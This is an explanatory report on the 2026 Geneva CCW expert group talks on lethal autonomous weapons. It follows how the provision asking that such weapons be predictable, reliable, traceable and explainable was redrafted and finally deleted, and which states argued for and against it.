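# Predictability and reliability requirements cut from the 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons

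## What was being negotiated in Geneva, and what force did the text have?

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. Since 2014 governments have discussed in Geneva whether such weapons need their own rules, mainly under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Early on 5 September 2026, an expert group of the treaty's member states adopted a report with a list of non-binding provisions on autonomous weapons. An earlier draft recommended, in subparagraph 39(c), that these weapons work predictably, reliably and traceably. The delegates cut that recommendation, mainly at the insistence of the United States and Russia.

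### The convention and its expert group

The CCW deals with weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its bans and limits are in protocols annexed to the treaty, including those on landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A further protocol would be the ordinary way to make binding law on autonomous weapons under the CCW.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a decision. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records the common complaint that this lets a handful of governments block what most others want, whereas the UN General Assembly can act by a two-thirds majority. The essay also gives the case for keeping the talks under the convention: an agreement on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the large military powers, and the expert group is one of the few places where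 they still discuss arms control. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (65 or more) can at least open talks without consensus, by having the UN Secretary-General convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

The expert group, whose full name is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, is made up of members who speak for their governments. In 2023 the parties gave it a three-year mandate, again under the consensus rule, to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, and the mandate left that choice open. Governments that wanted a treaty could therefore regard the work as preparation for one, while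 those that did not could still take part. Some advocates of a ban disliked the mandate, which *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* called "weak and without ambition".

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. By July 2026 this text had become the core of a draft final report, and in August he circulated further suggestions. When the last session opened on 31 August, he told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to machine-made transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That was not enough, so on the evening of 4 September he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that treats a meeting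 running past midnight as part of the previous day. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, 5 September.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The US military had its own, based on a weapon's ability to select and engage targets once someone has activated it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes some version of that idea as the predominant view.

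The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes the expert group's wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and some technical components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Delegates called this a "working characterization" and avoided the word "definition", which leaves later negotiators free to change it.

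The word "capable" means that a system counts as an autonomous weapon because of what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The Chair put this interpretation on record before adoption, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. On that reading, a weapon that its crew normally operates by hand is still an autonomous weapon if it can also find and attack targets alone.

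The other boundary depends on who chooses the specific target. A weapon falls outside paragraph 25 if the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target, or a specific group such as an enemy formation they have identified. It falls within the paragraph if they specify only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. Ireland and several other states thought the exclusion was too broad. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's judgement about a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther the weapon travels before it strikes.

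One example of such a weapon is Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, which Sari describes in an earlier Lieber Institute article, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are fair targets, compiled the library and set how close a match has to be, but no person picks the particular radar that the Harpy hits.

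An AI system that only recommends targets is legally distinct from an autonomous weapon, even if their software is similar. Israel has reportedly used such decision-support systems in Gaza, with a person deciding whether to attack the targets they propose. SIPRI notes that the definition in the group's drafts did not cover these tools. Subparagraph 39(c) would therefore not have applied to them, however heavily the person relied on the recommendation.

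It is harder to tell what counts as part of a weapon system when sensors, analysis software and launchers are networked. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the phrase "operating together" replaced a stricter test in earlier drafts, which required components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. Read literally, the new wording could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it can feed a targeting process that ends in an autonomous strike. It is unclear whether the delegates intended this. The Chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

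### The rules of war behind the text

The expert group had existing law to build on. States on all sides accept that the law of war, the rules that bind states and fighters in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules come up constantly.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that attackers expect as a side effect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible.

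In a legal review, a state checks, before fielding a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires these reviews, but not every CCW party has joined the protocol. Türkiye, which has not joined, objected when the Chair's August suggestions included wording from Article 36.

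The duty to verify targets shows why a text on autonomous weapons might address predictability. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular object under attack, not to a class of objects. Mobile rocket launchers are military targets, but the vehicle a sensor has just detected may be an ice-cream van. Nobody can make that final check before launching a weapon like the Harpy, because nobody yet knows what it will find, so the machine has to make it. Sari concludes that commanders may delegate the check only if they can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, disagrees about the machine's role. It holds that people must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful.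 They could hardly do that with a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee, so both positions require predictability.

The June 2026 draft named four properties, and each has a short working meaning:

- A system is predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its behaviour and effects under foreseeable conditions of use.
- Its reliability is the probability that it performs its function correctly under stated conditions.
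- It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct afterwards what it received, what it did and what it caused.
- It is explainable if it can give a person an understandable account of why it behaved as it did.

### "Must", "should" and the weight of a recommendation

The drafts mixed prohibitions, requirements and recommendations. In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), some paragraphs open with "It is prohibited". One of these bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Others use "must", as in the requirement that states ensure individual accountability in accordance with their existing obligations. The section on a weapon's life cycle, from design to use, opens with softer wording, under which states, "in addition to their legal obligations, should" review their weapons, test them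 in realistic simulations, train their operators and counter bias in the data.

That opening meant that the listed measures were not legally binding. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the words about legal obligations so that the measures could become requirements. Subparagraph 39(c) was also a "should" provision. Its supporters often called it a requirement, which fits its content but overstates its legal force.

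Even the word "must" created no legal duty in this text. On the first morning, after Türkiye complained that "should" was turning into "must" in several paragraphs, the Chair reminded delegates, "We are not making a legally binding instrument." Before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it read "must" as reflecting obligations a state already has, applying only as far as those obligations go, and adding none. On that reading, the text uses "must" where the law already binds states and "should" where the group considers something good practice.

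Governments still fought over the wording. The December version of one paragraph provided that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair explained that "should" was no better because it risked weakening duties that states already have. He removed the paragraph that day. The United States asked on the same day that the text state legal principles accurately and make clear that everything else was not law.

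Delegates spent a night arguing over non-binding recommendations mostly because treaty negotiators tend to start from an existing text. A provision already in that text stays unless someone gets it removed, and a "should" can become a "shall" in negotiation. Adding a missing provision requires a sponsor and, in a consensus forum, everyone's assent. For this reason, the ICRC urged states in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep the draft elements as a "baseline" for treaty talks, and it named paragraph 39(c) among the parts they had to retain. Belgium's delegate called the September draft a foundation and said that "the only way to build from here is up". Türkiye also recognized that the text could shape a treaty, and insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

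The text could also influence practice more slowly, without a treaty. The British delegate expected it to prompt discussion in "legal and technical environments" outside the diplomatic one, and militaries could write a recommendation to test weapons or keep records into their manuals and purchasing contracts. It is hard to foresee how much of this will happen. The group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 endorse the elements, but "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

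### Where states stood before the session

Support for moving to negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, starts from a joint statement that Brazil delivered for 42 countries in September 2025. By the end of that year, 46 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, and four more during the final session brought the total to 76. Of these, 70 are parties to the CCW. The group included states with arms industries, such as France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. A larger group of 130 states had at some point supported a binding instrument in general terms. The 76 states supported versions of the text that predate the final week's cuts.

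Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed any new binding instrument, arguing that existing law suffices (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Reuters). They did not oppose the non-binding list as such, and both said during the last week that they wanted a consensus report. After the adoption, Russia told a preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged and it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

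The Geneva talks work by consensus, so the number of supporters is a poor guide to the outcome. Among the 26 countries that spoke most in the March session, Automated Decision Research found 13 in favour of a binding instrument, eight that did not support one and five that had not declared a position. Russia spoke more often than any other country.

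## What did the drafts ask for, and what did the adopted report keep?

The passage on predictability was removed from the text twice. In November 2024 the Chair's draft listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but by December 2025 it listed none of them. All four were restored in June 2026. The passage was rewritten twice over the summer and removed again on the last day of the talks.

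The rewrites changed how well a weapon should perform and whether the standard covered only the machine or also the results of using it. The table shows the passage alongside the recommendations on understanding and testing because the passage depended on them. The numbers in the table are paragraph numbers from each draft.

| Version | Predictability passage | Understanding and testing |
|---|---|---|
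| 26 November 2024 | All four properties | No clear requirement that users understand the system |
| 18 December 2025 | None of the four; effects should be "adequately anticipated and controlled" | Capabilities and limitations "are understood"; testing includes "realistic simulations" |
| 5 June and 7 July 2026 | 39(c) in July: all four return; targeting functions "adequately predictable and reliable" | 39(a) in July: "realistic and variable" environments |
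| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | 40(c): "adequately" goes; effects as well as functioning should be predictable | 40(a): "realistic" goes; simulations that "can assess their performance" |
| 3 September 2026 | 39(c): "adequately" returns before "reliable"; "predictable" moves to the second half; "explainable" goes | Capabilities and limitations "can be understood"; the Chair announces no change on testing |
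| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | Deleted | Not among the reported cuts |

### The first disappearance

A few months after the November 2024 draft appeared, the British advocacy group Article 36 assessed it in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*. The paper listed the four properties among the core elements of effective rules on human control, along with limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and a ban on systems changing without human control. It also identified two main gaps: the draft did not strongly address weapons that target people, and it lacked a clear requirement for users to understand a system and its potential effects in the setting where they meant to use it.

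A year later, the GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 no longer contained any of the four words. It recommended that states ensure people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations.

The list of drafts shows that the four properties were removed either in one of the spring 2025 revisions or in the December version. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, compiled by a disarmament programme that follows the talks, lists a revised Box III (the part on prohibitions and human control) dated 6 March 2025 and an updated rolling text dated 12 May. The September drafts revised only Box I, on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

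The December text opens by saying that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on its formulations. That may partly explain why it omits the four terms, since several governments disliked them. It can't be the full explanation, because the text kept a paragraph against manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons, and several governments later attacked that paragraph.

Instead of a predictability clause, the December text recommended that states ensure the effects of an autonomous weapon can be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by those responsible for using it. States could do this by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon makes on its own.

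Requiring foreseeable and contained effects is different from requiring a predictable weapon. Suppose that a weapon built to attack patrol boats sometimes mistakes fishing boats for them, and nobody can tell in advance when it will. A navy could still use it for an hour over water closed to all civilian shipping. The effects would be foreseeable and contained because only military boats would be within reach. The navy would have followed the December recommendation, but not one requiring the weapon to identify targets predictably. The December wording set no standard for the weapon's designers and let commanders make up for erratic behavior by restricting where and how they used the weapon, as militaries already do with many imprecise weapons.

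One neighbouring measure that did concern the machine itself was that states should ensure the system could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". That would prevent a weapon from unexpectedly changing its task while in use, but it would not prevent errors by a model that stays fixed.

### The return in June and July 2026

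The Chair circulated a new rolling text on 5 June that restored the four properties. The passage was subparagraph 39(c) in the draft final report of 7 July (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1). In August, the ICRC described it as requiring the identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and as applying all four properties to the weapon's operation and functioning.

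The opening sentence of paragraph 39 recommended that states ensure an understanding of the weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, and of its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Three subparagraphs set out means to that end. Subparagraph (a) dealt with testing, (b) with guidance and training, and (c), which contained the passage, with the weapon's own behaviour. When delegates discussed the paragraph on 2 September, the Chair asked them to read (c) together with the opening sentence, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, a weapon should be predictable so that people can understand it, and the passage did not set a separate performance standard.

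Even so, (c) was the only part of paragraph 39 that gave a reason to conclude that a weapon was not good enough. Testing produces knowledge about a weapon and training passes it on to crews, but neither changes how the weapon behaves. An army could find in tests that a seeker misidentifies one vehicle in five, train its crews to expect this, and so comply with both (a) and (b).

The passage also connected the recommendations on design to those on human judgement and accountability, as Pakistan's delegate explained in the same United Nations transcript. Under another paragraph, people were expected to use the effects they anticipated to judge whether an attack would be lawful. They can do so only if they can foresee the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and the weapon then behaves that way consistently (reliability). Later paragraphs dealt with individual accountability and the investigation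 of incidents. Investigators need a record of what the weapon did (traceability) and an account of why (explainability). Pakistan called the four properties the "load-bearing connection" between these parts of the text.

The Chair made a similar point to Türkiye, whose delegate had argued that it is unsettled which individual is responsible when a machine has picked the target. The Chair replied that this difficulty was exactly why the text contained terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability.

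### What the August wording changed

Paragraph 39(c) was numbered 40(c) in the Chair's August suggestions, which had an extra paragraph earlier in the text. Delegates read parts of it aloud on 2 September. The United Nations transcript records one sentence, under which the identification, selection and engagement functions should operate in a predictable and reliable manner, and the weapon's functioning and effects should be "predictable, explainable and traceable". "Reliable" therefore applied only to the targeting functions.

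The Chair had taken out the qualifier "adequate" because he considered it ambiguous. Unlike the July wording, the August wording left no room to decide how much predictability was enough for a given weapon and use. Türkiye pointed out that, read literally, it could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. France asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently", a qualifier that it traced to the group's own 2023 report. The change made the passage stricter but probably harder to defend in the negotiations, since even some supporters of the passage wanted the qualifier back.

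The other change added the weapon's effects. The July text had covered how the weapon operates but not what its operation would cause, which the Chair called an omission. A weapon may function entirely predictably, recognising a radar truck and hitting it as its designers intended, but how many people the explosion kills still depends on who is standing near the truck and whether it is parked beside a fuel depot. Engineers can work on making a weapon's functioning predictable in a laboratory or on a test range, but predicting its effects also depends on what commanders know about the place and time of the attack.

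Israel objected to this extension in particular, arguing that it implied more certainty than the law of war requires. It proposed keeping the first half, with "sufficiently" added, and deleting the second. That version would have kept a standard for the targeting functions but dropped everything about effects, records and explanations.

Subparagraph (b), on training, changed less. The December text covered those in the chain of command and the weapon's human operators, while the August text covered those in the chain of command "and in control of" the weapon. The Chair explained that the people who control a system are not always the same as those in the broader chain of command.

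### The revised draft of 3 September

On the morning of 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft report, CRP.1/Rev.1, in which the passage was again numbered 39(c). The revision restored "adequately", this time before "reliable", moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence, and removed "explainable". According to that day's United Nations transcript, the Chair said that he had added "further clarification on what is meant and required by these concepts".

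With the qualifier back, states could again set the level of reliability according to the weapon and its use. Moving "predictable" probably mattered less. In August the word appeared in both halves, which was partly redundant because a weapon's functioning includes how it identifies and selects targets. A standard for its functioning as a whole therefore covers those steps.

Dropping "explainable" removed a requirement distinct from traceability. A traceable weapon leaves a record from which investigators can establish, for example, that it classified a vehicle as a rocket launcher, how high it scored the match and when it fired. The record need not show which features of the image led the model to that classification. After 3 September the draft still recommended the record, but no longer an explanation of why the weapon classified a target as it did. France had said the day before that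 full explainability "may not always be possible or necessary" for weapons using machine learning, but it had asked for a softer word rather than a deletion.

The opening sentence of paragraph 39 also changed. States should now ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "can be understood", where the earlier wording was "are understood". The Chair's reason was that understanding is difficult to ensure. The United States had proposed the same three words on 2 September. A state would have fallen short of the earlier wording if its crews did not understand the weapon. It is now enough that the weapon and its documentation make understanding possible, and actual understanding depends on the training in subparagraph (b).

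### How "realistic" testing became simulation

The December 2025 version of the testing subparagraph recommended "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The ICRC described the July version as covering testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Adding "variable" is useful because a target-recognition system can perform well in a desert in summer and badly in the same desert after rain.

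The August suggestions removed the word "realistic" and said instead that simulations should be able to assess the weapon's performance. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the Chair explained that nobody had settled what makes a simulation realistic. He also recalled that the drafters had, over time, limited the wording to simulations so that nobody could read it as permission to use a battlefield as a testing ground.

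Any simulation that produces a score can be said to assess performance. If it contains only clean images of military vehicles in good weather, the score will be high but a poor guide to how the system would perform in a town at dusk with buses and ambulances in the street. "Realistic" was vague, but it did refer to how closely the test resembles the place of use, and the value of the score depends on that resemblance. Ireland wanted the word back for the related reason that purely virtual simulations would not give enough certainty about how a system performs in changing conditions.

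Several delegations looked for a substitute. The ICRC suggested simulations that "to the extent feasible, are representative of" the expected operational environment, and Belgium and India supported this. The United Arab Emirates proposed "anticipated operational conditions". Russia proposed simulations "in the operational environment", which would have tied the test to the place of use, but Brazil warned against any wording that might suggest tests in real operations. Testing in conditions closer to war reveals more about the weapon, but it may also come closer to experimenting on the people who live in the area.

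The Chair announced no change to the testing subparagraph when he presented the 3 September draft. None of the wordings delegates discussed set an error rate or a minimum number of trials, or required that anyone outside the state developing the weapon see the test results.

### What the last day removed

In closed talks on 4 September, the final day, the group removed the language on operating in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The article relays an account by *The Washington Post*, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. The deletion of subparagraph 39(c) removed the last reference to traceability as a property the weapon should have. Over the final week, the group also cut the references to ethical considerations, the closing paragraph on design and development, and the paragraph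 on manufacture and transfer.

IANS also reports the loss of a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack, but the drafts were less specific. The December 2025 text recommended "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular about the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander could make that assessment once, before launch, for every target the weapon might find. Reviewing each target before each strike would be a far stronger safeguard, but it would fit poorly with the weapons under discussion, which by definition select and engage targets without an operator intervening.

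The paragraph numbering roughly indicates how much else delegates cut. On 3 September the elements ran to paragraph 47. In another United Nations transcript, from shortly before adoption, Türkiye refers to the report's recommendations, which come after the elements, as starting at paragraph 46(a). Delegates had therefore deleted at least two whole paragraphs in the last two days, or merged them into others.

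### What remained around the gap

The reported cuts did not include the provisions on testing, training, legal review or bias. Each of these was fairly settled by the last days, though some had changed from their original form.

The provision on legal review became firmer between December 2025 and the summer, when "should" was changed to "must", qualified by "as appropriate" and by each state's existing obligations. It covered both new weapons and later modifications. The December text called for review of a modification if it had a "significant" impact on the targeting functions or the anticipated effects, and "significant" later became "substantial". New Zealand observed that a state may need a review to find out whether an impact is substantial, and suggested "material", which the Chair adopted throughout the text on 3 September. The threshold matters for software because an update that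 retrains the model that recognises targets can change how the weapon behaves without any change to its hardware, and the state has to decide whether that calls for a new review.

The summer drafts went slightly further on bias than the December drafts. Under them, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible" unintended bias, and the text now mentioned bias in AI models as well as in data sets. A separate paragraph dealt with automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too much. The United States wanted both paragraphs tied more closely to harm to civilians but did not ask to remove them. Neither paragraph substitutes for 39(c). A system with no systematic bias against any group can still make frequent random errors.

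Two parts of the text dealt with anticipating a weapon's effects. Paragraph 32 of the July draft banned the use of weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Israel wanted the word "anticipated" struck. The United States considered the paragraph unclear and duplicative, but said it could work with "the concepts of limiting and anticipating". The second part was a list of practical limits on target types, duration, area and scale, which had become shorter. The ICRC complained in August that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An observer organisation asked on 2 September for the limit on the number of engagements to be restored. Removing any of these limits gives a commander more to foresee, which makes the weapon's predictability more important.

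The word "reliability" might survive in the provision on testing. On 2 September the United States objected to subparagraph (c) but offered to move part of it into the sentence on testing, which would then have recommended testing and evaluation "to assess the reliability" of the weapon, including its targeting functions. Press accounts of the final day discuss the words "predictable" and "reliable" as descriptions of how the weapon should operate, but do not show whether "reliability" was included in the testing provision. If it was, its role is narrower than in 39(c), because a state could follow the recommendation by measuring a weapon's reliability and recording the result, then field the weapon even if its reliability was poor.

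## Who wanted the requirements removed, and on what grounds?

In the open debates of the last week, only the United States and Israel asked to delete all of subparagraph 39(c). Russia objected to most of its terms but offered to define them, and China wanted three words deleted. Most delegations that spoke on the passage wanted to keep it, some with a softer qualifier. The subparagraph was cut in closed talks on the last day, and the best-known account of who removed it comes from one newspaper report.

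The debate before that is on record in the machine-made United Nations transcripts, which are unofficial, so a quoted word may occasionally be wrong.

### The week in the conference room

Delegates spent Monday 31 August and Tuesday 1 September mainly discussing what counts as an autonomous weapon and how people should control one, and they reached 39(c) on Wednesday. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the Chair asked them to look for compromises on the concepts and not to remain "stuck in a discussion over whether it should or should not be deleted". The demand to delete it was evidently an old one. By lunchtime he was calling the four properties "the abilities" and conceding that they needed more work.

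According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of Thursday 3 September, Denmark, Finland and Bulgaria supported that day's revised draft as it stood, and Germany's ambassador said that "nothing" kept Germany from joining consensus. Norway was more guarded, calling the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warning that it would struggle to accept anything weaker. The Chair thought the text was "almost consensus".

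The Chair then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. At paragraph 39, the United States said it would prefer to delete subparagraph (c), and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended it. With six more requests to speak, the Chair said he assumed nobody had a "magic solution" and set the paragraph aside. The evening consultations from Tuesday to Thursday covered other parts of the text, so 39(c) was still unsettled when the last day began.

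The table groups the main positions that delegations took in open session on Wednesday and Thursday.

| Request | Delegations |
|---|---|
| Delete the subparagraph | United States; Israel (from Thursday) |
| Define the terms before including them | Russia |
| Remove or reconsider some terms | China ("predictable", "explainable", "traceable"); India ("explainable", "traceable"); United Kingdom ("traceable") |
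| Keep it in a softer form | Türkiye, France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, United Arab Emirates, South Korea |
| Keep the four concepts, or those that remained | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway, Spain, Ukraine, Panama, Peru, Chile, Mexico and others |

### Undefined terms

Russia objected that nobody had explained what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, according to the United Nations transcript of Wednesday morning. It did not include reliability in that list. It offered to work on definitions, either inside the subparagraph or separately, but said it would have a problem with merely mentioning the terms.

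A government has good reason to be careful about accepting an undefined technical term in a list that could become part of a treaty, because it cannot know how later negotiators will interpret the term. India had the more practical worry that it did not know what "explainable" and "traceable" would require of weapon designers. The United Arab Emirates supported the aim of an appropriate level of predictability and reliability. But it noted that predictability, traceability and explainability had no agreed technical or legal definition, and it did not want the text to present them as absolute technical requirements.

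The debate supported some of this. According to the UN transcript of the afternoon session, the United Kingdom explained that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The British delegate thought "explainable" covered this well enough and suggested using that word alone. The Chair's draft the next morning dropped "explainable" instead. In the speech where it questioned "traceable", India also asked for "proper tracing and record keeping" of the weapons themselves, so that terrorists could not get hold of them. That kind of tracing concerns where a weapon is and has little to do with what its software did.

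Ireland, which supported the passage, replied that people in many disciplines already know and understand the four concepts. Norway, also a supporter, argued that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept, and that these four were clear enough to serve as starting points for later work.

On Thursday afternoon a speaker from Nottingham University went further and read out a one-sentence definition of each term. Russia spoke many times after that but did not address the definitions. When the Chair reached paragraph 39, Russia proposed new wording for the testing provision and did not mention (c). One afternoon is little time to study a definition, and Russia may have said more in closed talks. Still, the lack of definitions is only a weak reason to delete the passage, because definitions could be written, as Russia itself had offered to do.

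Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, accepted that the worry about meaning was valid and suggested spreading the substance of the four terms over the rest of the text instead of listing them in one place. It argued that much of the substance was already there. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the recommendation to understand a weapon's capabilities covered explainability. Traceability was the least represented, so it proposed adding a sentence recommending that states keep records "such as operational logs". With that sentence, the group could have dropped 39(c) and kept most of its content.

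The plan depended on the other provisions surviving. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, Brazil said the final report fell short of recognizing the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. The ICRC said a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons was missing from the final text, according to the meeting's United Nations transcript. So the provision that Utrecht University relied on for predictability was also gone, at least in its earlier form.

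### How far the law of war goes

The delegate of the Philippines described the room as split into two camps. One held that the law of war is the only standard autonomous weapons need to meet, and the other that such complex weapons need further guardrails. The American objection fits the first camp's position.

On Wednesday the United States said that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because the law of war contains no such norm. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern attacks, so an army that never fires a weapon because it understands it poorly has broken none of them. A separate recommendation to understand the weapon, or to make it predictable, would therefore add a new standard to a document that readers might take for a summary of existing law. The United States offered to work with some of the terms if the text tied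 them to those three rules. It also offered to move reliability into the testing provision, which would have kept one of the four properties as something to measure.

On Thursday the United States raised two objections. It said that paragraph 39 and the two paragraphs on bias lacked a "clear nexus" to their purpose, compliance with the law of war. This objection was probably negotiable, since Pakistan was open to such a link, Ireland thought it could be useful, and Switzerland was willing to study wording. The United States also had a "more fundamental concern" with 39(c), particularly its terminology, and preferred to delete it. It was also willing to work with the concepts, but expected that to take "quite a bit more work", and by Panama's count the group had 25 hours left.

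Switzerland asked in reply how a state can comply with the law of war if it cannot predict its weapon's effects, for instance when it estimates civilian harm. Brazil had argued similarly that predictability and reliability follow directly from the need to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Both arguments address the American demand for a link with existing rules, but they do not show that the law already requires everything in 39(c). Several defenders of the passage, which used the verb "should", thought it could include measures that the law does not already require. Norway said that the measures might not be direct legal obligations but would help states meet the obligations they have. Ireland called the law of war "a floor, not a ceiling", and pointed out that the CCW's own protocol on mines contains technical design specifications that go well beyond the general rules.

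The disagreement was partly about the expert group's purpose. If its task was to restate the law accurately, the American objection was strong. But its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and "other possible measures", taking the existing protocols into account, which allowed it to do more than restate the law.

Israel also objected on legal grounds, focusing on the words "traceable" and "explainable". It found it unclear what precise standard they set and how they related to compliance. It also had difficulty with predictable effects. When discussing a related paragraph, it said the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information reasonably available before an attack. It added that unexpected things often happen in battle and do not make a weapon unlawful.

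Pakistan answered the point about compliance. On Wednesday it had set out how foresight, consistency and a record of events each support a different part of the text, and on Thursday it added that it failed to see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. Nobody in Thursday's open session really answered the question about the standard, such as how detailed a record would have to be or how long a military should keep it. A definition could have settled some of these details.

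On Wednesday, Israel was willing to keep the first half of the passage with a qualifier. On Thursday afternoon, after the Chair's concessions had moved the text partly in its direction, it singled out "traceable" and supported deleting the whole subparagraph. Peru, responding to the same draft, considered 39(c) already a compromise and said that if others reopened the passage, it would want "explainable" back.

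### A standard no learning system can meet

Türkiye never asked in these sessions for 39(c) to be removed, but it wanted "adequately", or something like it, restored. On Wednesday it said that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". A model that has learned from examples will receive inputs in use that were not among them, and its makers can estimate how often it will make errors but cannot rule them out. Every such system would fail a standard that specified no degree of predictability, so the standard would not help anyone tell good systems from bad ones.

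Hardly anyone opposed adding a qualifier. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan asked for the same kind, and the United Kingdom suggested "sufficiently". Australia said the weapon has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its use lawful. This was the most useful version of the argument because it specified what the weapon should be adequate for. Norway considered a qualifier unnecessary, since a good-faith reader would not demand certainty, but it could accept one. Pakistan said on Thursday that it was "not seeking absolute predictability" and would consider any qualifier.

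The Thursday draft added an adverb to qualify "reliable" but left "predictable" unqualified. Türkiye thanked the Chair and asked for a second adverb to qualify "predictable". That change would apparently have satisfied it, so Türkiye does not belong among the governments that wanted the passage removed, even though it agreed with Washington on much else.

Ukraine, which is fighting a war with these technologies, supported the predictability and reliability criteria and called the passage "ordinary common sense". Its delegate said that any responsible user of such a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable. Buyers and users do not always know how a weapon will behave, and a recommendation gives them grounds to ask, even though an opponent could object that militaries who already want reliable weapons don't need one.

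### Interference in national affairs

China gave a different reason from the other objectors. On Wednesday it proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", saying this would respect each country's jurisdiction and military circumstances and avoid interfering in domestic affairs. The three words appear together in the second half of the August sentence, so China may have been willing to keep the first half, on predictable and reliable targeting functions.

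The objection doesn't fit 39(c) well, because the passage gave no outside body a right to inspect a weapon or see its records, and each state would have judged its own systems. South Korea suggested moving the content into a separate paragraph with a gentler verb, such as "are encouraged to", a compromise that might have helped. On Thursday China said only that it still had concerns about specific paragraphs, without naming them.

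### The last day

The public record for Friday 4 September is very short. In the United Nations transcript of the evening session, the Chair reads out his understanding of the definition, Türkiye makes a statement, and the Chair stops the clock and sends the parties to Room 3 for 7.30 p.m. "to finalise and adopt the final report". According to a notice on the page, the recording was shortened from 3 hours and 14 minutes to nine minutes. The cut probably removed silence, because the transcript comes from the longer version and contains only about nine minutes of speech.

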